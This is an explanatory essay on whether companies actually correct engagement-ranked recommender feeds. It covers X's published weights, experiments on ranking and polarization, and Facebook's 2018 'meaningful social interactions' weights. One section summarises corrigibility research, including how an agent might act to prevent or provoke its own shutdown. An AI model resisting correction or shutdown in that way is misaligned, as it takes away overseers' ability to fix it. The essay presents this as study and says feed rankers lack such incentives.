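# Can a company correct a recommender system that its business depends on?

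## How a recommender system is steered and what it means to correct one

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a Facebook feed, the videos on YouTube's home page or the next clip on TikTok. Its operator, the company that runs it and can change it, needs it because there is far more material than anyone could look through. In 2021, Facebook's system had to score an average of more than 1,000 posts a day for each of over two billion people, according to Meta's *How machine learning powers Facebook’s News Feed ranking algorithm* (2021). The Explore page on Instagram, which Meta also owns, picks from billions of items for hundreds of millions of daily visitors, according to Meta's *Scaling the Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023). Because nobody could edit feeds of that size by hand, engineers choose an objective, a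 quantity for the software to maximize, and this determines the order of the posts.

Most objectives are based on engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, comments, shares and time spent. Engagement is easy to count and brings in advertising money. But people also engage with things that upset or mislead them, or that they later wish they had skipped. A correction is a change that an operator makes to a running system to reduce this kind of harm.

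### From opening the app to an ordered feed

Meta's engineers explained their system with an invented user, Juan, who opens Facebook a day after his last visit. Since then, one friend has posted a photo of a spaniel and another a video of a morning run. A page he follows has posted an article on the Milky Way, and his cooking group has posted four sourdough recipes. The software first gathers candidates, including everything Juan's friends, groups and pages have posted since his last login, older posts he hasn't seen, and posts he has seen on which his friends have since started a conversation. A rough model that needs little computation then narrows these to about 500. For each remaining post, larger models estimate how likely Juan is to take actions such as liking it, commenting on it or sharing it. A formula combines those estimates into a single score, which is used to order the posts,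 and a final pass breaks up runs of similar items. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, gives much the same sequence and the same figure of 500.

Other feeds differ in the details. X, formerly Twitter, adds posts from accounts the user does not follow. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through X's public code, reports that the system narrows a few thousand candidates to 35 posts. Feeds also check for harmful material at different stages. Facebook's main feed does this before the main scoring, while Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* does it at the end.

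### The score

The formula is a weighted sum:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₖ × pₖ)

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each w is a weight that sets how much that action counts. The probabilities come from models trained on past behaviour, such as how often Juan interacts with the friend who went running. People set the weights, either directly or through tests they design, and the operator uses them to specify what it wants more of.

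X's recommender weights are the easiest to look up because the company published the working values on 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link, −43.2 for pressing "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of times people have taken it. Reports need a very large weight to affect the score because they are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes. Readers divided 234 by 0.5 and mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, so X's engineers added a note to the code the next day to correct this.

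The following example applies the formula to two posts. Suppose a user follows a landscape photographer and a football commentator, neither of whom follows back. The photographer has posted a photo of a mountain, and the commentator has started an argument about a referee. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights for likes and replies are X's from August.

| Post | Like (0.5) | Reply (5) | "Not interested" | Score at −43.2 | Score at −55.72 |
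|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.087 | **0.074** |
| Quarrel | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.003 | **0.100** | 0.063 |

With the August weight on "not interested", the quarrel post scores 0.030 for likes plus 0.200 for replies minus 0.130, for a total of 0.100. The mountain post comes second with 0.080 plus 0.050 minus 0.043, or 0.087. In the last column, the posts and the predictions about the user stay the same, and only the "not interested" weight changes, from −43.2 to −55.72. This moves the mountain post to the top.

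That edit is a real one. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an analyst's running commentary on X's releases, records the "not interested" weight at −43.2 in August, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 by early December. The two posts in the table change places at exactly −50, so on these invented figures the quarrel would have lost its lead some time around the start of October. (X also raised the weight on likes over the same months, to 0.708, which would help the mountain further.)

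After adding up the sum, X multiplies the score of any post from an account the user does not follow by 0.75. If our user did not follow the commentator, the quarrel's score would drop from 0.100 to 0.075, below the mountain's even at the August weight. Lowering the score of a whole class of items without removing them is called a demotion. X uses this one to favour accounts the user follows, but operators also demote posts to reduce harm, when a separate model classifies them as misleading, hateful or close to breaking the rules.

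All of this machinery works on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what the operator or the user actually wants. Meta says its aim is long-term value for people, which can't be measured directly, so its system predicts likes, comments and many other things instead. Meta says the feed has over 100 prediction models and concedes that no single prediction is a perfect gauge of value. Someone may reply to the quarrel, for example, because they enjoy arguing about football, or because they cannot let a stupid remark pass and will feel worse afterwards. The formula adds the same amount in both cases. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports research that traces the failings of X's feed to the same problem, which is that the system optimises for engagement and there are several kinds of engagement.

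### Advertising and the launch decision

Most of these services are free to users and are paid for by advertisers, whose advertisements appear between posts. Revenue is therefore roughly the number of users, times the sessions each one opens, times the advertisements seen per session, times the price of an advertisement. If a ranking change makes people scroll 1% less, the operator loses about 1% of its advertising slots. It can recover some of them by placing advertisements closer together, and scarcer slots may sell for a higher price, but revenue still tends to fall. Meta warns its investors that revenue may suffer "if our users decrease their level of engagement with our products". *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, sets this warning beside internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen took from the company.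 In one of them, a presentation from May 2018, an employee wrote that usage drops immediately wherever Facebook switches ranking off.

Operators find out what a change does to usage by running an A/B test. They give the changed version to a randomly chosen group of users, leave everyone else on the existing one, and compare the two. Because chance alone decided who got which, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is an effect of the change. Somebody then decides whether to launch it for everyone. YouTube's engineers wrote in 2016, in a passage that Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* quotes, that they constantly tuned their final ranking objective on live A/B results. Notes on Instagram's Explore page by ifding, in *Instagram Explore*, describe the aim of tuning weights as a trade-off that serves the operator's goals without hurting other important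 metrics. (Metrics that a change may not worsen beyond a set limit go by the name of guardrail metrics.)

A correction has to pass the same test as every other change. If it reduces both a harm and the number of sessions, the test will usually show the lost sessions precisely and within days, because the operator counts sessions for every user. The harm may be rare, slow to appear or hard to measure. The correction can therefore look bad on the dashboard even if everyone at the company cares about the harm.

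Short tests also miss slow effects. The 2018 presentation argued that ranking had changed what a Facebook friendship meant. Because the software hid dull posts from weak connections, adding more of them had no downside, so people accumulated them and became less inclined to share anything personal. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. Whoever was right, such a change takes months or years, and a two-week comparison would not find it. To detect slow effects, operators keep a holdout, a group of users who stay on the old version for months while everyone else moves to the new one. The documents that Cameron and colleagues list include a survey of a 2018 ranking holdout at Facebook. But a holdout can miss effects that spread between users, because friends on the new version may post differently, and their posts reach both groups.

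### Corrigibility and the operator

In AI safety research, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system "corrigible" if it goes along with whatever its makers consider a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. A corrigible system has to meet at least four requirements. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

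Whatever quantity an agent maximises, it will usually get less of it if somebody rewrites its goal, so it has an incentive to prevent the rewriting. It is hard to design a reward that makes the agent accept correction. Suppose it receives its ordinary utility as long as nobody presses a shutdown button, and a fixed reward for shutting down once somebody does. Soares and colleagues prove that if the reward is low enough, an agent that can influence whether the button is pressed will give up some utility to make a press less likely, and if the reward is high enough, it will do the same to make a press more likely. A reward that exactly matches what the agent could otherwise get removes both incentives in their simplest model, but none of the schemes they examined met all their requirements.

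Facebook's ranking software has none of these incentives. Soares and colleagues wrote a decade ago that engineers could simply stop and modify the AI systems of the time, and that problems would arise only when an agent had enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider, for example, disabling its own shutdown code. Some AI systems have since moved much closer to that description, but feed ranking models have not. A feed ranking model takes in data about a user and a post and outputs probabilities. X's weights are in a configuration file outside the model, and the model's outputs can't change them. Once engineers deploy a new value, old scores remain only in a cache that, on JOPR's reading, expires after three minutes.

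Whether a system resists correction and whether its operator makes the correction and keeps it are separate questions. For recommender systems, nearly all the difficulty lies with the operator. Practical corrigibility here means whether a technically possible correction is made and stays in place, given what the operator stands to lose. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes a recent example. Meta had said for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them. Its software had not become any easier to edit when, facing the attorneys general of almost every US state, the company agreed to a set of new features and settings for teenagers.

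An edit that meets no resistance may still miss its target, because people who post for a living study the weights and adapt. X gives a predicted reply a weight of 5, and some accounts write posts designed to draw replies. In November 2026, X added labels for such posts. According to X, these posts get no credit for predicted replies, but Mick could not confirm from the public code that the final switch for this rule was on.

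### Where an operator can intervene

The earliest point at which an operator can steer a recommender is the training data. Models learn from recorded behaviour, and the operator decides which behaviour to record and count. According to Antipov, X counts a complaint in ranking only if the post reached the complainer through the home feed. That should weaken campaigns in which a group shares a link to a post and reports it together. The next point is the choice of actions to predict. Facebook asks some users whether a post was worth their time, trains a model to predict the answer, and includes the prediction in the post's score along with the likes and comments. The answer is still a proxy, but it is closer to a considered judgement than a click is.

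Weights are the quickest thing to change, and operators change them a lot. In the version of the formula that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm*; by August 2026 it counted for five. But changing a weight can also affect posts the operator didn't mean to target. Giving replies less weight to reduce quarrels would also make the sourdough group's posts less visible, if its members often reply to one another. Facebook had problems of this kind when it changed its weights after 2018.

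Demotions are narrower because they act on only one class of content, but the operator needs a way to recognise that class. YouTube has outside evaluators assess videos, then trains models on their consensus to assess videos at scale. Such models make mistakes, and the operator has to choose which kind it prefers. X uses a spam detector that flags posts broadly, including some innocent ones. It keeps flagged posts out of strangers' feeds but not out of the feeds of the author's followers, who have asked to see them.

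The operator can also change the interface without changing the score, such as whether the next video starts automatically, whether the page ever ends, how often the app sends notifications, and which tab opens first. Facebook offers a non-personalised feed that shows posts from followed accounts in time order, but the app opens on the ranked feed and users have to find the other one themselves. Users can also adjust their own recommendations. Pressing "Show less" on Facebook temporarily lowers the score of that post and others like it, and a setting called "Reduce" lets people choose how strongly the company's demotions apply to their own feed. If few people use these settings, they hardly affect the operator's business, but they may also do little about the harm.

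### Four tests

Four questions apply to any attempted correction, at whichever of these points the operator makes it.

- **Did the system change?** A company can announce a new priority without altering a weight. Outsiders can seldom check. Even X's release of code earlier in 2026 left out the training data and the final model, as Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* noted.
- **Did the harm fall?** This needs a measure of the harm itself. A drop in views of demoted posts shows that the demotion works as a demotion, and people may still be no better off.
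- **What did it cost?** Lost sessions and revenue belong here, and so do costs to users, such as legitimate posts that a demotion buried by mistake.
- **Did it last?** A rollback, which undoes a change and restores the earlier version, can take as little as one edit to a configuration file. A correction that passed its A/B test in spring may be gone by autumn, and unless the operator publishes its weights, users have no direct way of knowing.

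## Finding out whether the ranking objective causes the harm

Suppose the user who follows a landscape photographer and a football commentator opens X and finds little except quarrels about referees. The ranking objective may be the cause, because X's formula favours posts that draw replies. The user's own choices may also contribute, since they chose to follow the commentator and may read all the quarrels. And the commentator may have noticed that arguments draw more replies than match reports, and stopped writing match reports. Reducing the weight on replies would correct a fault in the objective, but it would do less about a user who looks for quarrels, and it would change the commentator's habits slowly, if at all.

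An operator can't tell these explanations apart by looking at the feed, because they reinforce one another. Ranking shows the user a stranger's post, the user follows the stranger, and from then on the stranger's posts look like something the user asked for. Many older studies that found emotional posts got more engagement have this problem. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) points out that the users in those studies might have followed accounts that post emotional things.

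Showing that the ranking objective causes harm requires two findings, either of which can be true without the other. Ranking for engagement has to show people more of the harmful material than they would otherwise see, and seeing it has to do some harm.

Most experiments on this question concern American politics, so they reveal little about other harms, such as teenagers being unable to stop scrolling. Many of them measure affective polarization, which is how much people dislike supporters of the other party. Researchers usually ask for a rating from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on a "feeling thermometer". They often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves someone in the middle of a group of 100 up by about four places.

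### Turning the ranking off

The simplest test is to remove the ranking. A team of independent academics and Facebook employees did this during the 2020 US presidential election campaign, as Thorp and Vinson (2024) recount in *Context matters in social media*. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first and compared them with a control group who kept the ranked feed. The Facebook experiment had about 23,000 participants and ran from 24 September to 23 December.

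Without ranking, people used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content. The share of material from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in Facebook's ranked feed than in its chronological feed. Yet the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. Taken at face value, these results mean that Facebook's ranking reduced people's exposure to untrustworthy sources, and that three months of greater exposure did not change their politics.

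The economist Cunningham (2023) complained that discussion of the 2020 experiments had been "distressingly non-quantitative". He wrote that a sympathetic reader should take "no effect" to mean no effect larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, a shift of roughly one place in a ranking of 100 people. The experiments therefore rule out a large effect on the individual user within a few months, but not a small one that might matter across a whole electorate or over many years.

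Switching to a chronological feed also does more than remove the engagement objective. It removes the demotions that the operator added to restrain that objective, and it favours whoever posts most often. The participants kept the accounts they already followed, and nobody else's feed changed, so people who post for a living had no reason to change what they wrote. The Instagram half of the study is also out of date. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that it took place before the summer of 2021, when Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed under pressure from TikTok.

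### The dispute over the control group

The Facebook half has a different problem because the control group's feed changed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to reduce the spread of claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. They warned that readers might wrongly conclude that Facebook's everyday ranking protects people from misinformation.

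To estimate how much the emergency changes mattered, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset of news link views that Meta had given researchers. They compared trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets over the year around the experiment. Between 3 November 2020 and early March 2021, the untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by around 24%. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the emergency changes might account for a considerable part of the 40.9% gap.

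*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that Guess and colleagues stood by their process and results, and said they had always described their findings as more nuanced than Meta made them sound. Their 2023 paper acknowledged that a different ranking system in the control group might have given different results, but a general warning is no substitute for telling readers that the system had changed.

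For every 100 units of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's figure by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, which is still 22% below the chronological feed. By this rough estimate, the emergency changes would account for about half of the ranked feed's apparent protection.

The true figure could be higher or lower than that. The emergency changes covered only part of the experiment, and Facebook had withdrawn several of them by early December, which would make the adjustment too large. A surge of election rumours in the same weeks would have hidden part of the drop, making the adjustment too small. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used outside ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted everything posted by accounts with two or more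 reports against them.

The emergency changes cast less doubt on the result about attitudes. If they made the ranked feed unusually clean, they widened the difference in untrustworthy news between the two groups, yet the groups' attitudes still didn't diverge. In another experiment from the same project, researchers cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months and also found no measurable effect on a long list of outcomes (*Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, 2026).

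The dispute does show how much outside researchers depend on the operator. Guess and colleagues registered their plans in advance, as good practice requires, but Bagchi and colleagues observe that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The public still doesn't know when most of the 63 changes started and stopped. An operator that tests its own ranking has that record and should take it into account.

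### Turning the ranking on

In the summer of 2023, three years after the Facebook experiment, a team with no ties to X ran an experiment on X's feed (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026, *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*). The team paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people finished. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment turned ranking off for some participants and on for others.

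Turning off the ranked feed had no measurable effect on people's politics, just as in 2020. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted by 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index of policy priorities and current events. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Engagement among those who switched to the ranked feed rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

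Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the asymmetry. In their data, conservative posts were about 20% more likely to appear in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts by political activists about 27% more likely, while posts by news organisations were 58% less likely. People who saw conservative activists' posts in the ranked feed began to follow those activists. The researchers estimated that if these users had gone back to the chronological feed, they would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched saw in theirs. Someone who leaves the ranked feed after years of use still follows the accounts they found through it.

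Another possible explanation is that people who had picked the chronological feed before the experiment were unusual, since X opens on the ranked one. They were slightly older, more educated and keener on news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but these users may also have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as a stronger wish to control what they see. A shortage of participants can't explain why turning the ranking off showed no effect, because that comparison had about 3,760 people, while the one for turning it on had only about 1,200.

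The study covers only X's ranking in 2023, and a conservative shift is not in itself a harm. But it shows a problem for operators that test their objective by switching it off for existing users. They may find nothing, because the objective has already shaped whom those users follow.

### Comparing the feed with what users say they want

Switching experiments don't show whether the ranking overrides or serves people's wishes. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed than on the chronological one, which a defender of ranking can take as proof that they prefer it. Milli and colleagues asked users directly in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025.

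In February 2023, the researchers had 806 Twitter users install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The users then went through all the tweets in random order and said what emotions the author of each tweet expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

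Twitter's ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17. Across all subjects, users said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones (0.06), but for political tweets they wanted the ranked ones less (0.18).

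Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made of the tweets that each user said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets by the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level. Most of this problem went away when the researchers broke ties between equally valued tweets by choosing the less hostile one. The simulation could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so a real feed built this way might look better or worse.

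The audit recorded people's feelings just after they had read a tweet, and any irritation may have passed soon afterward. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The audit also probably makes the ranking look better than it is. Milli and colleagues used the newest tweets from followed accounts as their baseline, but the ranking had helped users find some of those accounts, as the later experiment on X confirmed.

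### Writing the objective from scratch

Audits and switching experiments both examine an operator's ranking as a whole, including its demotions and exceptions. Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders supply their own feeds, so researchers could write the ranking objective themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes their experiment, which William Brady led and *Nature* published. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users each received either a feed that ranked posts for engagement, as X and Meta do, a chronological feed, or a feed that reduced the influence of the most extreme users.

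The three groups drew on the same network over the same weeks, so the ranking objective is the obvious explanation for any difference between their feeds. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and by nearly 80% after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. This is the most direct evidence so far that an engagement objective can produce the pattern by itself, though Bluesky leans left and the researchers could only imitate the ranking that large companies use.

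The engagement feed did not change what its users posted, liked or shared. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (Kellogg Insight, 2026) reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with toxic posts. A small group of very active people produces most of the extreme material and most of the reactions to it, and a ranking that counts reactions then shows that material to everyone else. When an operator sees that "users" engage with a kind of post, it is worth checking how many of them do.

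The feed that limited extreme users contained less toxic material than the engagement feed, and after the election its users said that they enjoyed Bluesky more. The reason for the lower toxicity is less clear. The university's press release describes an algorithm that demoted people who post a lot and also lowered the probability of toxic posts. But in Kellogg Insight, published by the same university's business school, Brady says that the algorithm made no decisions about content. If the algorithm did target toxic posts, the fall in toxicity is no surprise, and the interesting result is that users enjoyed Bluesky more.

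### Changing the posts and watching the people

The evidence that engagement ranking increases hostile material is therefore fairly good, at least on Twitter and Bluesky. Reranking experiments test the separate question of whether this material harms the people who see it. Without needing the operator's permission, a browser extension intercepts the feed before it reaches the user and moves certain posts up or down, leaving everything else in place.

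*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and marked any post with at least four. Marked posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. After three days without changes, the extension moved marked posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others for a week, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

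People who saw about 91% fewer of these posts warmed to the other party by 2.11 degrees on the 100-degree thermometer, while those who saw 23% more cooled by 2.48 degrees. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-run trend in American partisan feeling. However, both results only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the plausible range for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness when asked while scrolling, but this difference was gone by the survey at the end.

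These results don't prove that X's objective favoured such posts. The marked posts got no more engagement than milder political ones. But political posts as a group got more engagement than other posts, so an engagement objective could still have ranked the hostile ones higher along with other political posts.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a test that lasted much longer than a week. They held a competition for alternative ranking algorithms, took three of the entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension applied these to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of American desktop users. The analysis covers 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' normal ranking. One algorithm ranked constructive posts higher, and another did this and also ranked toxic ones lower. A third showed posts that contradict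 party stereotypes, a fourth swapped in political posts likely to interest both parties, and a fifth added news from reliable sources.

Taken together, the five reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Ranking constructive posts higher had no significant effect unless the algorithm also ranked toxic ones lower, in which case the index fell by 0.042. Adding news reduced the index by 0.044. Support for partisan violence, well-being, empathy for the other side and knowledge of the news didn't change significantly.

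An effect of 0.027 is just under the limit Cunningham gave for the 2020 experiments. Those experiments also included hiding reshared posts and reducing posts from like-minded sources, and neither had a detectable effect. The experiments could have missed an effect as small as 0.027, so the two sets of results are compatible. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, and one modest result among ten would be weak evidence on its own, but this one falls between Piccardi's 2.1 degrees and the 0.96 degrees from an earlier experiment in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side.

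A correction can reduce one harm while making the product slightly less pleasant to use. The algorithms reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes.

### How much is user demand?

Meta has cited the 2020 studies as evidence that its platforms have less influence on politics and polarization than many people assume. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* accuses Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, of refuting a claim that no serious critic makes, and argues that nothing in the studies outweighs the evidence from inside the company.

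Independent researchers make a better case for demand. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) dispute three beliefs: that the average person sees a lot of problematic content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization. (The camps overlap, since Budak and Guess both co-wrote the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.) *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, which covers every active adult American user of the two platforms that year, supports the point about averages. The average user saw relatively little from untrustworthy sources, and exposure was highly concentrated.

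YouTube is the standard example. Studies of viewing records, which Milli and colleagues summarise, found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other sites. This suggests that viewers were seeking out extreme content, and it weakens the earlier criticism that YouTube's recommendations drew them into extremism step by step. In experiments published in 2025, Liu and colleagues simulated YouTube recommendations and found that short exposure to one-sided suggestions had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues consider such simulations inconclusive, because people may behave differently on the real platform.

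The argument holds up well for extreme channels and untrustworthy news, which reach few people, many of whom went looking for them. Retuning the objective to deal with these would change the feeds of a great many users for the sake of a few, who might find the material anyway. The simulated feed from the Twitter audit also supports the demand explanation, since people who chose their own tweets kept the attacks on their opponents.

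Demand is a much weaker explanation for the ordinary feed. On Twitter, the ranking showed people political tweets that they wanted less than the latest ones from accounts they followed. On Bluesky, changing the ranking objective changed how much outrage people saw, and most of them weren't engaging with the outrage. Subscriptions are also less reliable evidence of demand than the YouTube studies' conclusions require. Gauthier and colleagues showed that the ranking on X leads people to follow accounts. If YouTube's recommendations do the same, some of the subscriptions that researchers attributed to viewers' own choices began as recommendations.

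Time spent is ambiguous too. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, and people spent less time there and saw fewer advertisements. The experiment took place in the summer of 2022 with 742 users, one of the researchers writes in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Time spent is only a proxy for what people want, since they will read a nasty argument to the end without wanting another, but a company could describe the drop as evidence of demand for toxic content. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of time on X when they moved hostile political posts down, so the effect may depend on which posts are hidden or moved down, and how many.

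### What an operator needs to know first

An operator can run all of these tests on its own service, with far more people and a full record of what it changed. Before choosing a correction, it needs to know how much of the harmful material comes from accounts that users follow and how much from strangers whose posts the ranking added. A lower weight or a demotion works quickly on strangers' posts. If users follow the source, the operator also needs to find out whether they first saw it through the ranking. It can do this by keeping some new accounts on a chronological feed from their first day and tracking whom they follow.

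The company also needs to decide in advance the smallest effect that would matter, because this determines the size of the experiment. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people in each, where d is the effect in standard deviations. That is about 1,570 people per group for an effect of 0.1, and about 17,400 for an effect of 0.03. Facebook could find that many users in minutes, but those users would have to keep answering survey questions for months.

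The operator should test the change it is actually considering. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) criticizes studies that measure, for example, the average effect of leaving social media altogether, since engineers can't do much with the answer. A finding that the ranked feed is worse than a chronological one has a similar problem, because it doesn't identify which of a hundred predictions to reweight. Testing a similar change may not be enough either, since the Prosocial algorithms that sounded most alike did not all produce a significant effect.

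The contribution of the people who post is the hardest to measure. None of the experiments above could measure it, because each changed what only a few thousand people saw, which is too small an audience for commentators to change their posts. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would have a larger effect than theirs, as journalists, politicians and other prominent accounts adapted to it. Outside researchers can't test this with a browser extension. An operator would have to change the ranking for a whole country or another largely self-contained group of users, leave it unchanged in similar places, and track what people post as well as what they see.

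## Changing the weights: Facebook's feed after 2018

Facebook made a change on that scale in January 2018, when it gave every user's feed a new objective because people had become less active. Users had posted a third less in 2016 than in 2015, according to press reports that two pension funds cite in their complaint in *In re Meta Platforms, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2022), and comments, likes and reshares all declined through 2017. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2021, that staff feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist later wrote that the teams that studied the decline "never really figured out why". The teams concluded that the amount of video and other professional material in the feed was probably part of the problem.

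Most of what the public knows about the next three years comes from documents Frances Haugen took from the company. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* reports that redacted copies reached 17 American news organisations, and that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested the selection was misleading. The record has gaps. When Cameron and colleagues published a batch of ranking documents, they held back two parts of a series explaining the new objective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, notes that few of the documents date from after the first half of 2020. A memo also shows only what its author thought, and the company may have decided otherwise.

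### Weights in just over a month

Facebook responded to the decline with a metric called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The News Feed team adopted it as a goal in November 2017 and wanted it ready by the end of the year, which left little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note from 21 December that explains how the team chose the weights. Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five of its largest countries what feedback they found meaningful to give and to receive. The team also used experiments that had given some posts slightly more likes and others slightly more comments to predict how many new posts people would write in response. The weights therefore combined estimates of what users valued and what would get them to post again.

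The note gives these values for the first half of 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Roughly speaking, a comment was significant if it had at least five different words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. According to Hagey and Horwitz, an RSVP was worth 30 points. Facebook could then multiply the points for an interaction between two people by a number based on their relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

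The survey supported some of these choices better than others. People said that who they interacted with mattered more than how, which is a reason to have the multipliers. But many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A reshare with a sentence added still earned as much as thirty likes. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told Metz that the survey looked limited, since the note mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. A friendly five-word comment such as "What a beautiful dog, Anna" would have earned 30 points, the same as a hostile one such as "You people make me sick".

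Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Motives inside the company were mixed. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

The new objective worked as a remedy for falling activity. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But when Facebook repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had got worse.

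### Why quarrels scored well

In Narayanan's reconstruction, Facebook's formula is a weighted sum of predictions, like X's, but the total also rises or falls with how close the user is to the person who posted the item.

Juan, the invented user from Meta's explanation, sees two posts in his feed. One is a friend's photo of a spaniel, and the other is an article attacking a politician that an equally close friend shared. The probabilities are again made up.

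| Post | Like (1) | Reaction (5) | Significant comment (30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Article | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | **1.20** |

Juan is six times as likely to like the spaniel post, but the article ranks first because he is three times as likely to comment on it. His 3% chance of commenting accounts for three quarters of the article's score.

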